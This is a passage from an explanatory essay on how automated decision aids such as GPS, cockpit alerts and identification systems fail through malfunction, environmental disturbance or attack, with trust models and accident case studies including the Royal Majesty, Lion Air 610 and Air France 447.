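# How automated decision aids fail through malfunction, environmental disturbance and attack, and what each cause means for the operator who relies on them

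## What is an automated decision aid, and in what ways can it fail?

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a human operator information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include collision alarms in cockpits, electronic charts on ships' bridges, software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans and military displays that merge many sensors into one picture. Their operators include pilots, ships' officers, clinicians and analysts. Much of the research on decision aids comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and a good part of it concerns what operators do when the aid is wrong.

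Suppose the officer on watch on a cargo ship, approaching a strait at night, sees the ship's position on the electronic chart jump half a mile east, onto land. The radar still shows the coast where she expected it. A few seconds later the position returns to the channel, then jumps again. The cause could be a corroded antenna cable, a burst of solar activity that disturbs the satellite signals while the receiver works properly, or a transmitter on shore that somebody has set up to feed ships false positions. The screen may look the same in each case, and she has about a minute to decide whether to steer by the chart position.

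### Trust, reliance and calibration

The officer relies on the marker if she lets it determine or influence what she does. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust roughly as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. They place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

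Trust and reliance are at different points in that chain, so an operator can have one without the other. He may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because checking takes too much effort. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, describes a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people checked less, and used the automation more, as checking became more demanding. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, reliance by watching what people do and trust usually by questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, provided the basis for one such questionnaire. According to Daly, they found that trust and distrust are opposites, so a single scale can measure both.

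Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts an aid and how reliable the aid is. An operator overtrusts an aid when his trust exceeds its capability, and distrusts it when his trust falls short. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An operator whose trust barely changes when an aid drops from 95 to 60 percent correct has poor resolution, even if his trust was about right at the start. Resolution may be more important than calibration for understanding failure, because a failure is a change in what the aid can do.

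Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, which is unwarranted reliance on an aid. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust tends to lead to disuse, which is the failure to use an aid that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also found disuse in the laboratory, where people sorted items into two classes with the help of a classification system. Participants who were poor at the task relied less than they should have on a system that was much better at it.

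Automation bias is the best-known form of misuse. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, quoted by Daly, describe it as using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. In a 1997 study by Conejo and Wickens, an Army target-recognition tool sometimes pointed at the wrong object. Pilots were still very likely to choose that object, even though they knew the true target and could see it on the display. Experience does not seem to prevent these errors. *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001) describes simulator studies in which many experienced airline pilots made both kinds of error.

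### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

The simplest decision aid either gives an alarm or stays silent. Douer and Meyer call such binary alerts the most widely used kind, common in flight decks, control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for detecting rare events against a noisy background, sorts each alarm or silence into one of four outcomes. As an invented example, suppose an aid watches for threats in 100 cases, 10 of which contain one.

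| | Threat present (10 cases) | No threat (90 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 9 |
| Aid stays silent | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 81 |

This aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, but only 9 of its 18 alarms are correct, because threats are rare and the many harmless cases produce as many alarms as the few dangerous ones. When it gives no alarm, it is right 81 times out of 82. An operator needs both of these figures, but she doesn't know either if she knows only that the aid is "90 percent reliable."

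Compliance means acting when the aid gives a warning, rather than staying passive because it is silent. If false alarms triple to 27, only 9 of 36 alarms are correct, but silence is still correct in 63 of 64 cases, about as often as before. The operator then has much less reason to comply, but almost as much reason as before to relax when the aid is silent. If instead misses rise from 1 to 5, a threat is present in 5 of the 86 cases in which the aid is silent, or about one in 17, compared with one in 82 before. Silence is then no longer enough reason for her to get on with other work.

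How much should this change what she does? She usually has some evidence of her own, such as a radar echo, and signal detection theory gives a threshold for acting on it. In the form that Douer and Meyer use, the threshold is

β = (1 − P)/P × (V₁ − V₂)/(V₃ − V₄)

Here P is the probability of a threat before she weighs her own evidence. V₁ is the value of rightly holding back, V₂ of acting for nothing, V₃ of catching a real threat and V₄ of missing it. She should act when her own evidence is at least β times as likely under a threat as without one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the second fraction equals 1 and only P matters. With no aid at all, P is 0.1 and β is 9. An alarm or a silence changes P, and so moves the threshold:

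| State of the aid | β after an alarm | β after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 81 |
| False alarms tripled | 3 | 63 |
| Misses up from 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 16 |

After an alarm from the normal aid, the operator needs only evidence that barely favours a threat before she acts. After silence, she should require overwhelming evidence, but only about a fifth as much once the aid's misses have multiplied. The calculation assumes that errors in her own evidence are independent of the aid's errors. A common-cause failure, one event that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together, violates that assumption and makes the threshold invalid.

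Operators respond to false alarms in the direction β indicates, though they do not compute it. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury et al., 1998) warns that operators eventually disregard an aid with many false alarms, and that ignoring it can be catastrophic when an alarm is real. Misses should also reduce operators' trust in the aid's silence, but probably more slowly, because a false alarm interrupts the operator at once, whereas a miss comes to light only when the harm arrives, if it ever does. People also handle missing signals badly. The same paper lists "absence bias" among its decision errors, a tendency to ignore sources when the absence of an indication is itself the clue.

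### Three causes, and where the division comes from

These figures don't depend on why the aid is wrong, so a tripling of false alarms could come from any of the causes the ship's officer might suspect. A malfunction is an unintended failure in the aid's hardware, software or connections, such as the corroded cable. An environmental disturbance is a change in surrounding conditions, such as the solar burst, that makes an intact aid give wrong or missing output. An intentional attack, such as one using the transmitter on shore, is deliberate interference with the aid, its inputs or its display by someone who wants the operator to decide badly.

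Attack was a late addition to this list. In 1996 and 1997, Llinas and colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo studied decision aids in "information warfare" for the US Air Force. The military uses that term for efforts to deny, corrupt or destroy an opponent's information while protecting one's own. The group focused on data fusion processors, software that combines reports from many sensors to estimate who is where and who poses a threat. An attacker might, for instance, insert false data into a radar stream so that antiaircraft missiles miss. The group pointed out that earlier researchers studying trust in automation had not considered "hostile penetration" of the computer. Those researchers had assumed that the machine might be imperfect but would not be working against its operator.

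Llinas and colleagues drew on a theory of trust that the psychologist Bonnie Muir had adapted from the sociologist Bernard Barber. Barber broke trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that a partner is competent, and that the partner will act in good faith. An ordinary malfunction mainly damages the expectation of competence. Llinas and colleagues argued that corrupted information can violate all three, although they thought the expectation of good faith would mostly survive unless the attack was massive. That seems too mild, because a small falsehood timed for the one decision that matters can make the aid work against its operator as surely as a large one. They also noted that the effects of an attack can resemble an intermittent failure, which leaves the operator with a symptom but no obvious cause.

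The Buffalo work distinguished attack from malfunction more clearly than it distinguished environmental disturbance from either. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (Bisantz and Seong, 2000) describes the group's experiment on failure cause. Daly lists its conditions as sabotage, hardware or software failure, and an unspecified cause. Still, the 1998 report by Llinas and colleagues contains a reason for treating the environment separately. People tend to attribute a failure to lack of ability when the actual cause is an extremely difficult domain, so the report wanted users to understand both the limits of the aid and the complexity of the world it works in. Unintended failures can therefore be divided into malfunction, where the aid itself is faulty, and environmental disturbance, where the aid is intact. Attack, which is intentional, is the third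 cause.

Another report from the same Air Force directorate, dated the same month, shows what the list looked like without an enemy on it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, wanted to predict how much work a pilot would hand over to cockpit automation, and extended an earlier equation for trust over time to do so. They distinguished three types of fault:

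- imperfect heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that aim at acceptable advice and sometimes yield a false alarm or a poor route;
- hardware failure, as when a tripped circuit breaker disables a radar or a display;
- software and data errors, including coding mistakes, wrong database entries, faulty data communication and bad specifications.

The example is a single-seat attack mission that crosses the front line at low altitude, probably at night, over ground with many threats. The enemy endangers the aircraft throughout, but the fault list doesn't include tampering with the decision aid.

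The omission may do little harm for predicting workload, but it matters more when the operator has to decide what an error means for the next reading. For example, a wrong entry in a threat database could be a clerk's typing mistake or an enemy's plant. A typing mistake could be anywhere, and most missions will never touch it, whereas an enemy would put the false entry on the route they want the pilot to fly. The entry and the display are identical in both cases, but the aid's past error rate is a fair guide to the future only if the error was a typing mistake, because an attacker can choose when and where the aid goes wrong.

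Earlier research on trust had left out the attacker. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) observe in *Position* that research on adversarial attacks against AI has a different gap. It mostly studies fully autonomous systems and overlooks operators, the people who interpret, adjust and act on an AI's advice.

### Ordinary errors and mixed causes

It is more useful to separate the errors of an imperfect heuristic from failures, although Raeth and Reising count those errors as faults. The normal aid in the table above makes ten errors in every hundred cases with no broken part, no change in its surroundings and no attack. It makes these errors because it has to judge uncertain evidence. A designer who makes the aid less prone to false alarms, without making it better at telling threats from harmless cases, will cause it to miss more threats. A failure in any of the three senses is a departure from this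 normal performance.

Operators can find it hard to see when an aid has departed from its normal performance. With a false-alarm rate of one in ten, a sound aid will still produce three or more false alarms in ten harmless cases about 7 percent of the time. An aid whose rate has tripled will produce two or fewer about 38 percent of the time, and so appear normal. Llinas and colleagues note that people read too much into small samples and prefer a definite cause to chance, so that they "see coincidences as conspiracies". An operator who has just heard about an attack may therefore mistake a chance run of errors for an attack.

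These causes can overlap or combine. A defect that a saboteur plants in the software is an attack because someone intended it, even if a technician would call it a bug. A storm that weakens a satellite signal does far more damage if the backup receiver has already failed unnoticed than if it still works. An attacker may also wait for a storm, because officers expect bad readings in bad weather and have less reason to look for another explanation. Even if they found a corroded cable the next morning, that would not rule out an attack from a transmitter on shore.

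## What does a malfunction look like, and how do operators respond to it?

A corroded antenna cable, like the one the ship's officer might suspect, could blank the position display, make the position jump, or leave the display looking normal. She sees the display and not the cable, so it makes sense to sort malfunctions by how they appear to the operator.

The easiest malfunction to handle is a complete loss of output. If a power supply fails and the screen goes dark, the operator knows she must manage without the aid. An obvious fault is nearly as easy, because either the reading is impossible, such as a ship's position on land, or the aid's own checks catch the bad data and show a warning flag. Intermittent errors often come from loose connectors that open and close with vibration or heat, or from software defects that need a rare combination of inputs, so the aid may work perfectly whenever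 a technician tests it. A steady bias is an error of the same size every time, usually from a miscalibrated sensor or a wrong constant in a program. (Ice can also push a sensor's readings off, but then the cause lies outside the aid.) An aid can also give plausible output that is wrong, often because its software has lost a measurement and substitutes an estimate or repeats the last good value. This is a silent failure if nothing noticeable marks the substitution. A plausible wrong reading is usually worse than a dead screen, because the operator goes on acting on it.

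Malfunctions can also be acute, where the fault passes and the aid recovers, or chronic, where the fault persists. The resulting error can be constant, with the same size each time, or variable, changing unpredictably from one reading to the next.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

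The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" order. Shortly after departure, he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. According to a letter from the NTSB, the GPS antenna cable came apart at its connection about 52 minutes into the voyage. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. Dead reckoning does not account for sideways drift from wind and current.

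The receiver indicated the change in four ways. It chirped for one second. It also continuously showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. The receiver marked its data as invalid in the stream it sent to the autopilot, but according to the NTSB, the autopilot's program did not check for that marking. Finally, it closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

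The autopilot therefore kept the estimated position on the planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship itself west-southwest. According to the NTSB, the autopilot's off-track alarm had a limit of 200 metres, but the estimated position never strayed that far from the track. The error grew for more than 30 hours, longer than the 24 Lee and See give.

On the last evening the crew had several chances to notice the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing westward for more than a day. At about 18:45 he saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the target by eye, but he assumed it was the buoy and told the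 master that the ship had passed it.

After 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes, about 30 miles away. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had not seen the next buoy, but he later told the master that he had because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

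The master had visited the bridge repeatedly and looked at the plotted positions and the radar map. Both took the ship's position from the same receiver, so their agreement did not confirm that the position was correct. The officers also used that position to interpret everything else they saw, including an ambiguous radar target and a buoy that never appeared. The NTSB listed overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause, which also cited poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. The design deserves a large share of the blame, because a one-second chirp and a few small letters gave the crew little reason to doubt a position that looked right for a day and a half.

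### Lion Air flight 610

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had more warnings than they could sort out, unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who had few warnings of the fault. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The main account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

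The trouble began with an obvious fault when warning flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display on 26 October, according to the Indonesian news site Medcom.id. After the flags reappeared, mechanics replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement introduced a steady bias, reading 21 degrees too high, which the installation test did not detect.

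That one sensor affected several systems. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude readings and to decide when to warn of a stall. The sensor also controlled MCAS, software that trims the nose down when the angle seems too high. MCAS acts by itself, so it is not a decision aid, but the displays and warnings around it are.

The accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* reports that during take-off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side as the nosewheel left the runway. Seconds later the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. According to KNKT, when the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, the controller answered 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and the first officer's 1,040. KNKT also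 reports that the captain called for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed and got no reply.

At 23:22:33 UTC, the wing flaps finished retracting and the automatic trim pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. At 23:23:00 a recorded voice warned of low airspeed, just as the controller read a ground speed of 322 knots from his radar. Eight seconds later the minimum and maximum speed markers on the captain's display met, which left no safe speed between them. The first officer took more than a minute to find the airspeed checklist and at one point told the captain there wasn't one. From 23:25:27, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed it back up.

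At 23:30:48 the captain handed control to the first officer. The captain had learned by practice how much correction the trim needed, but the first officer had spent the preceding minutes on the radio and the checklist. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter than the captain's, and within a minute the trim had moved almost fully nose-down while he pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. Meanwhile, the captain told the controller that he could not determine the altitude because all the instruments disagreed. The flight recorder stopped at 23:31:54.

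Another crew had met the same failures on the previous flight and landed safely. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator quoted in Fortune (2018), wanted to know why that crew had coped and the next had not. The first crew had stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the stabilizer trim, without knowing that a sensor was wrong. An alert should have shown that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that it was not working, so the crew could not report the bad sensor to the mechanics either. An operator can sometimes survive a malfunction without diagnosing it if she can deal with the symptom, but the fault remains for whoever uses the aid next.

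### How trust falls and recovers

Accident reports rarely show how far crews trusted their instruments from one minute to the next. In 1992 the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray measured this kind of trust in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in an experiment summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each controlled either by hand or automatically. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust had risen slowly while the pump worked, and it dropped sharply after both faults. Although a pump is not a decision aid, its operator also has to decide whether to accept the machine's output.

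Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising reproduce, multiplied out, it is

Tₜ = 0.570 Tₜ₋₁ − 0.740 Fₜ + 0.296 Fₜ₋₁ + 0.062 Pₜ − 0.013 Pₜ₋₁

T is trust, F is the size of the fault and P is performance, as a percentage of the best the operator and machine could achieve together. The subscript t means the current trial and t−1 the one before. F is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent.

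The first term carries forward 57 percent of the previous trial's trust, so trust changes gradually. The second subtracts 0.74 points for each step in the size of a current fault. The third adds back 0.296 points per step on the following trial, so a continuing fault lowers trust less per trial than a new one. In the fourth term, a 10-point fall in performance lowers trust by about 0.6 points, whatever the cause, and the last term slightly offsets that loss on the next trial.

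Suppose performance has been steady at 80 percent, which gives a trust of 9.1. A 30 percent fault then occurs, and performance falls to 60 percent. In the first column below, the fault is acute and performance returns to 80 percent on the next trial. In the second, the fault is chronic but the operator learns to work around it, so performance also returns to 80 percent. In the third, the fault is chronic and performance stays at 60 percent.

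| Trial | Acute fault | Chronic fault, operator compensates | Chronic fault, performance stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault begins) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| In the long run | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

In the middle column, trust rises a little although the pump is still broken. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) reports that the original participants did regain some trust while a fault continued, but that their trust did not return to its previous level. The equation wrongly predicts full recovery from any acute fault. It also predicts that trust settles at 11.4 when performance is 100 percent, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

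The equation therefore summarises one experiment well but is a poor basis for exact predictions elsewhere. Raeth and Reising report that including data from more than one trial back did not improve its fit, but the participants were inexperienced and the task was slow. They suspected that experienced pilots would weigh a longer history of the aid's behaviour, and built that assumption into their own model without data from pilots to support it.

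### Steady and unpredictable errors

Trust depends on more than the size of a fault. Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar plant and varied how accurately a pump followed its settings and how accurately its display reported the pump's behavior, with both constant and variable errors. Their work is the usual source for the idea that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large steady one.

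An operator can correct a steady error once she knows about it. If a pump always delivers 20 litres a minute too little, she asks for 20 more. If another pump is right on average but strays by about 5 litres in either direction, no fixed adjustment will correct it, and she must keep watching it. A machine's mean squared error is b² + s², where b is its steady bias and s is the typical size of its unpredictable error. The first pump starts with a mean squared error of 400 and the second with 25. Once the operator compensates for the bias, the first pump's falls to 0, while the second's is still 25.

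An operator can learn to compensate for a constant error only if she can see the true value. But a constant fault deep inside a system can look variable to her. The sensor on flight 610 had a constant bias, but the pilots received changing warnings and airspeeds, and no display showed them a steady 21-degree error to subtract.

The effect may also be weaker than commonly believed. Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the Muir and Moray experiment with 12 male students in Japan, expecting variable errors to reduce trust more and to slow its recovery. In that experiment and a later one with engineering students, the type of failure had relatively little influence on trust. Lee suggests that users care more about whether a failure brings a serious risk than about what kind it is. The replication had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The argument from correctability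 therefore still seems sound, but it would be unwise to count on a large difference between types of failure.

### The first failure

In all these experiments the participants could see that the machine was performing badly, but a wrong diagnosis from a decision aid is easier to miss. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and some versions also recommended or carried out the repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates.

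The first experiment had 56 students, some of whom worked without the aid. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students accepted it. Only 7 of them had skipped any necessary checks; the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not.

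To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just looked at, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when the display had shown it to be much lower. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer may have made a related mistake with his buoy, although a radar echo is ambiguous, unlike the students' readings.

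Half of the 88 students had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. The early failure also cut the students' trust sharply, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, much longer than Lee and Moray's equation would suggest. Even as their trust returned, they kept opening 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for students without an early failure. So an operator who says she trusts an aid again may still be checking it more carefully than she would have without the failure. This is a good argument for letting operators see an aid fail in training, though the session lasted only a few hours and it is unknown whether the caution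 would last for months.

### One success or failure at a time

Lee and Moray's participants met two faults in 50 trials. Yang and colleagues studied what happens when errors are common by asking 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants then rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

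A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one failure cancelled out about three successes. If these averages held throughout, trust would stay level with an aid that is right about 73 percent of the time. The final trust ratings roughly fit this estimate, at 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the one at 80 percent and 82 for the one at 90 percent.

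Participants also judged the aid by the outcome. When they had first chosen the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer, although the aid had made the same error. Their trust rose most, by 1.9 points, when they switched from a wrong answer to the aid's correct one. An operator who judges an aid this way will be too lenient after errors that happen to do no harm, which are the safest ones to learn from.

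After every trial, the computer also showed these participants whether they had been right, an advantage many operators lack. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no such feedback until the ship hit the shoal.

### Errors by AI aids

More recent studies use AI systems whose errors are harder to explain than those of a faulty pump. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people viewed a series of 14 images, each with an AI's classification. They played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. In most conditions the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and the researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it came.

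A severe mistake on the last image reduced trust the most, to an average of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.4 after a minor mistake in the same place. The same severe mistake reduced trust less when it came earlier in the series. This agrees with the older work, in which trust falls immediately after an error and recovers as the aid continues to perform well, so a final error leaves no time for recovery. The stakes also mattered, since the differences between conditions were significant only among participants in the military role. Some of them remained wary after a severe early error even though every later classification was correct, which Lee and Moray's equation would not predict. However, Freel and colleagues measured only trust, and nobody in the study had to act on the AI's output.

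There is less evidence on reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that most had measured attitudes or intentions. Only one, Klingbeil et al. (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors. Its participants reported lower trust afterwards, but their reliance fell by less, and many continued to follow the AI too readily. These studies do not establish what people do once they know the cause of an error, but other experiments have tested this directly.

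In both the life-support experiments and the Klingbeil study, people's behaviour after an error did not match their trust in the aid. Manzey's students stayed careful after their trust had begun to recover, whereas Klingbeil's participants kept relying on an aid they had come to trust less. This difference may be because the students had been trained to check each diagnosis against the readings, so they could be more careful without giving up the aid. Someone with no quick way to check an AI's advice can only follow it or do without it, and may keep following it despite her doubts.

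## How can an intact aid go wrong when its surroundings change?

If a solar burst made the ship's position jump, a technician who tested the receiver the next morning would find nothing wrong with it. Changed surroundings can cause an intact aid to go wrong in three ways. Ice, glare, solar bursts or deliberate jamming can block a sensor or distort its readings. The mix of cases can change, so that the same output means something different. And a learned model, whose rules come from past examples instead of a programmer, can be given cases unlike those examples, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

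An aid can pass its self-test in all three situations, because a self-test compares the aid with its specification. It might check that the power supply gives the right voltage, the memory is intact and each sensor returns a signal within its normal range. But the output also depends on an assumption about the world, for example that air can flow freely into a probe, that friendly vehicles carry transponders, or that next year's patients will resemble last year's. Testing the components cannot show that such an assumption no longer holds. Comparing sensors with one another can reveal a problem, but works less well when the same conditions affect them all.

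### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. The difference between the two grows as the aircraft flies faster. A heater keeps each probe clear of ice, but at high altitude a dense cloud of ice crystals can fill the tube faster than the heater can clear it, without leaving ice on the outside. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the calculated speed falls with it, although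 the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The A330 has three of these probes, each feeding a separate speed calculation, so that the pilots can lose one and still know their speed. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked all three within moments. This was a common-cause failure, and having separate probes could not protect against it because all three were in the same cloud. The investigators found no malfunction in the computers that control the probes' heating.

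A false airspeed also corrupts other readings. The BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet with a 30-knot headwind, in which icing lowers the indicated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3:

| Reading | True value | Value with iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed shown to the pilot | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
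| Wind | 30 knots, headwind | 249 knots, tailwind |

The computer finds the wind in the last row by subtracting true airspeed from ground speed. The aircraft measures its ground speed without the probes, and that speed is 461 − 30 = 431 knots. With true airspeed shown as 182 knots, the computed wind is a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 knots. This absurd figure would reveal the fault, but only to a pilot who had time to look at it.

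The captain of flight 447 was on his rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, because the computers could no longer reconcile the airspeed readings. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft's central warning display listed the systems that had dropped out but had no message warning that the speeds were unreliable. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA suggests could make a crew fear flying too fast and so raise the nose.

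The co-pilot who was flying took manual control and raised the nose to 11 degrees over about ten seconds. At 02:10:16 his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which the pilot sets a known nose angle and engine thrust and so needs no speed reading. The aircraft lost real speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet.

The flight director, another decision aid, made things worse. It is a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that shows him how to steer. The bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed, but the crew did not switch the system off, so the bars returned whenever two readings agreed again. At one point they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute. Four seconds before the main stall warning began, they returned with a slight nose-up instruction, although the pilot needed to lower the nose.

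The icing was brief, and the left-hand speed was correct again after 29 seconds. The right-hand speed, which the pilot flying was using, took longer to recover, partly because his colleague had switched that display to the third speed source. The BEA thinks the colleague may have borrowed this step from the procedures for a failed or iced source. Switching suited a fault in one source, but ice had affected all three, and the second was about to recover while the third was still wrong. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots.

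By then the aircraft was stalling: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped and was silent during the deepest part of the stall, because the computers treat the angle of the airflow as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, and they cannot give a stall warning without a valid angle. This rule is meant to prevent spurious warnings. About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, but the speed readings then became valid and the warning began again. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28.

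The ice caused the pilots to lose their speed readings for less than about a minute, but it was not the only cause of the crash. The BEA also lists unsuitable control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. Blaming only these two pilots would be too simple, because crews in the similar incidents that the BEA studied did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either. The co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise had none of the warning messages that filled their display on the night of the crash.

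### When "unknown" changes its meaning

The second kind of disturbance can occur even when every sensor is working perfectly. Armed forces use a system called identification friend or foe, which sends a coded radio query and waits for a coded reply from a transponder. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a system that identifies friendly platforms if they carry such a transponder. It cannot identify an enemy, as the trade publication Military Embedded Systems points out. A vehicle that does not reply is therefore "unknown". Dzindolet and colleagues discuss what happens to this kind of combat identification aid when many friendly forces without transponders arrive.

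Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator faces 100 vehicles, 40 hostile and 60 friendly. All the friendly ones carry transponders, and 5 percent of their replies fail to get through. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an "unknown" vehicle is hostile:

P(H|U) = P(U|H) × P(H) / [P(U|H) × P(H) + P(U|F) × P(F)]

If 40 percent of vehicles are hostile and 60 percent are friendly, and the aid labels every hostile vehicle and 5 percent of friendly ones "unknown", then the probability that an "unknown" vehicle is hostile is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6), or 93 percent. The operator learns from experience that "unknown" nearly always means an enemy.

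Then 60 allied vehicles without transponders arrive. The share of hostile vehicles falls to 40 in 160, or 0.25. Of the 120 friendly vehicles, 63 now register as unknown, so P(U|F) rises to 0.525. P(H|U) becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.525 × 0.75), or 39 percent. The table compares this with two other possible arrivals.

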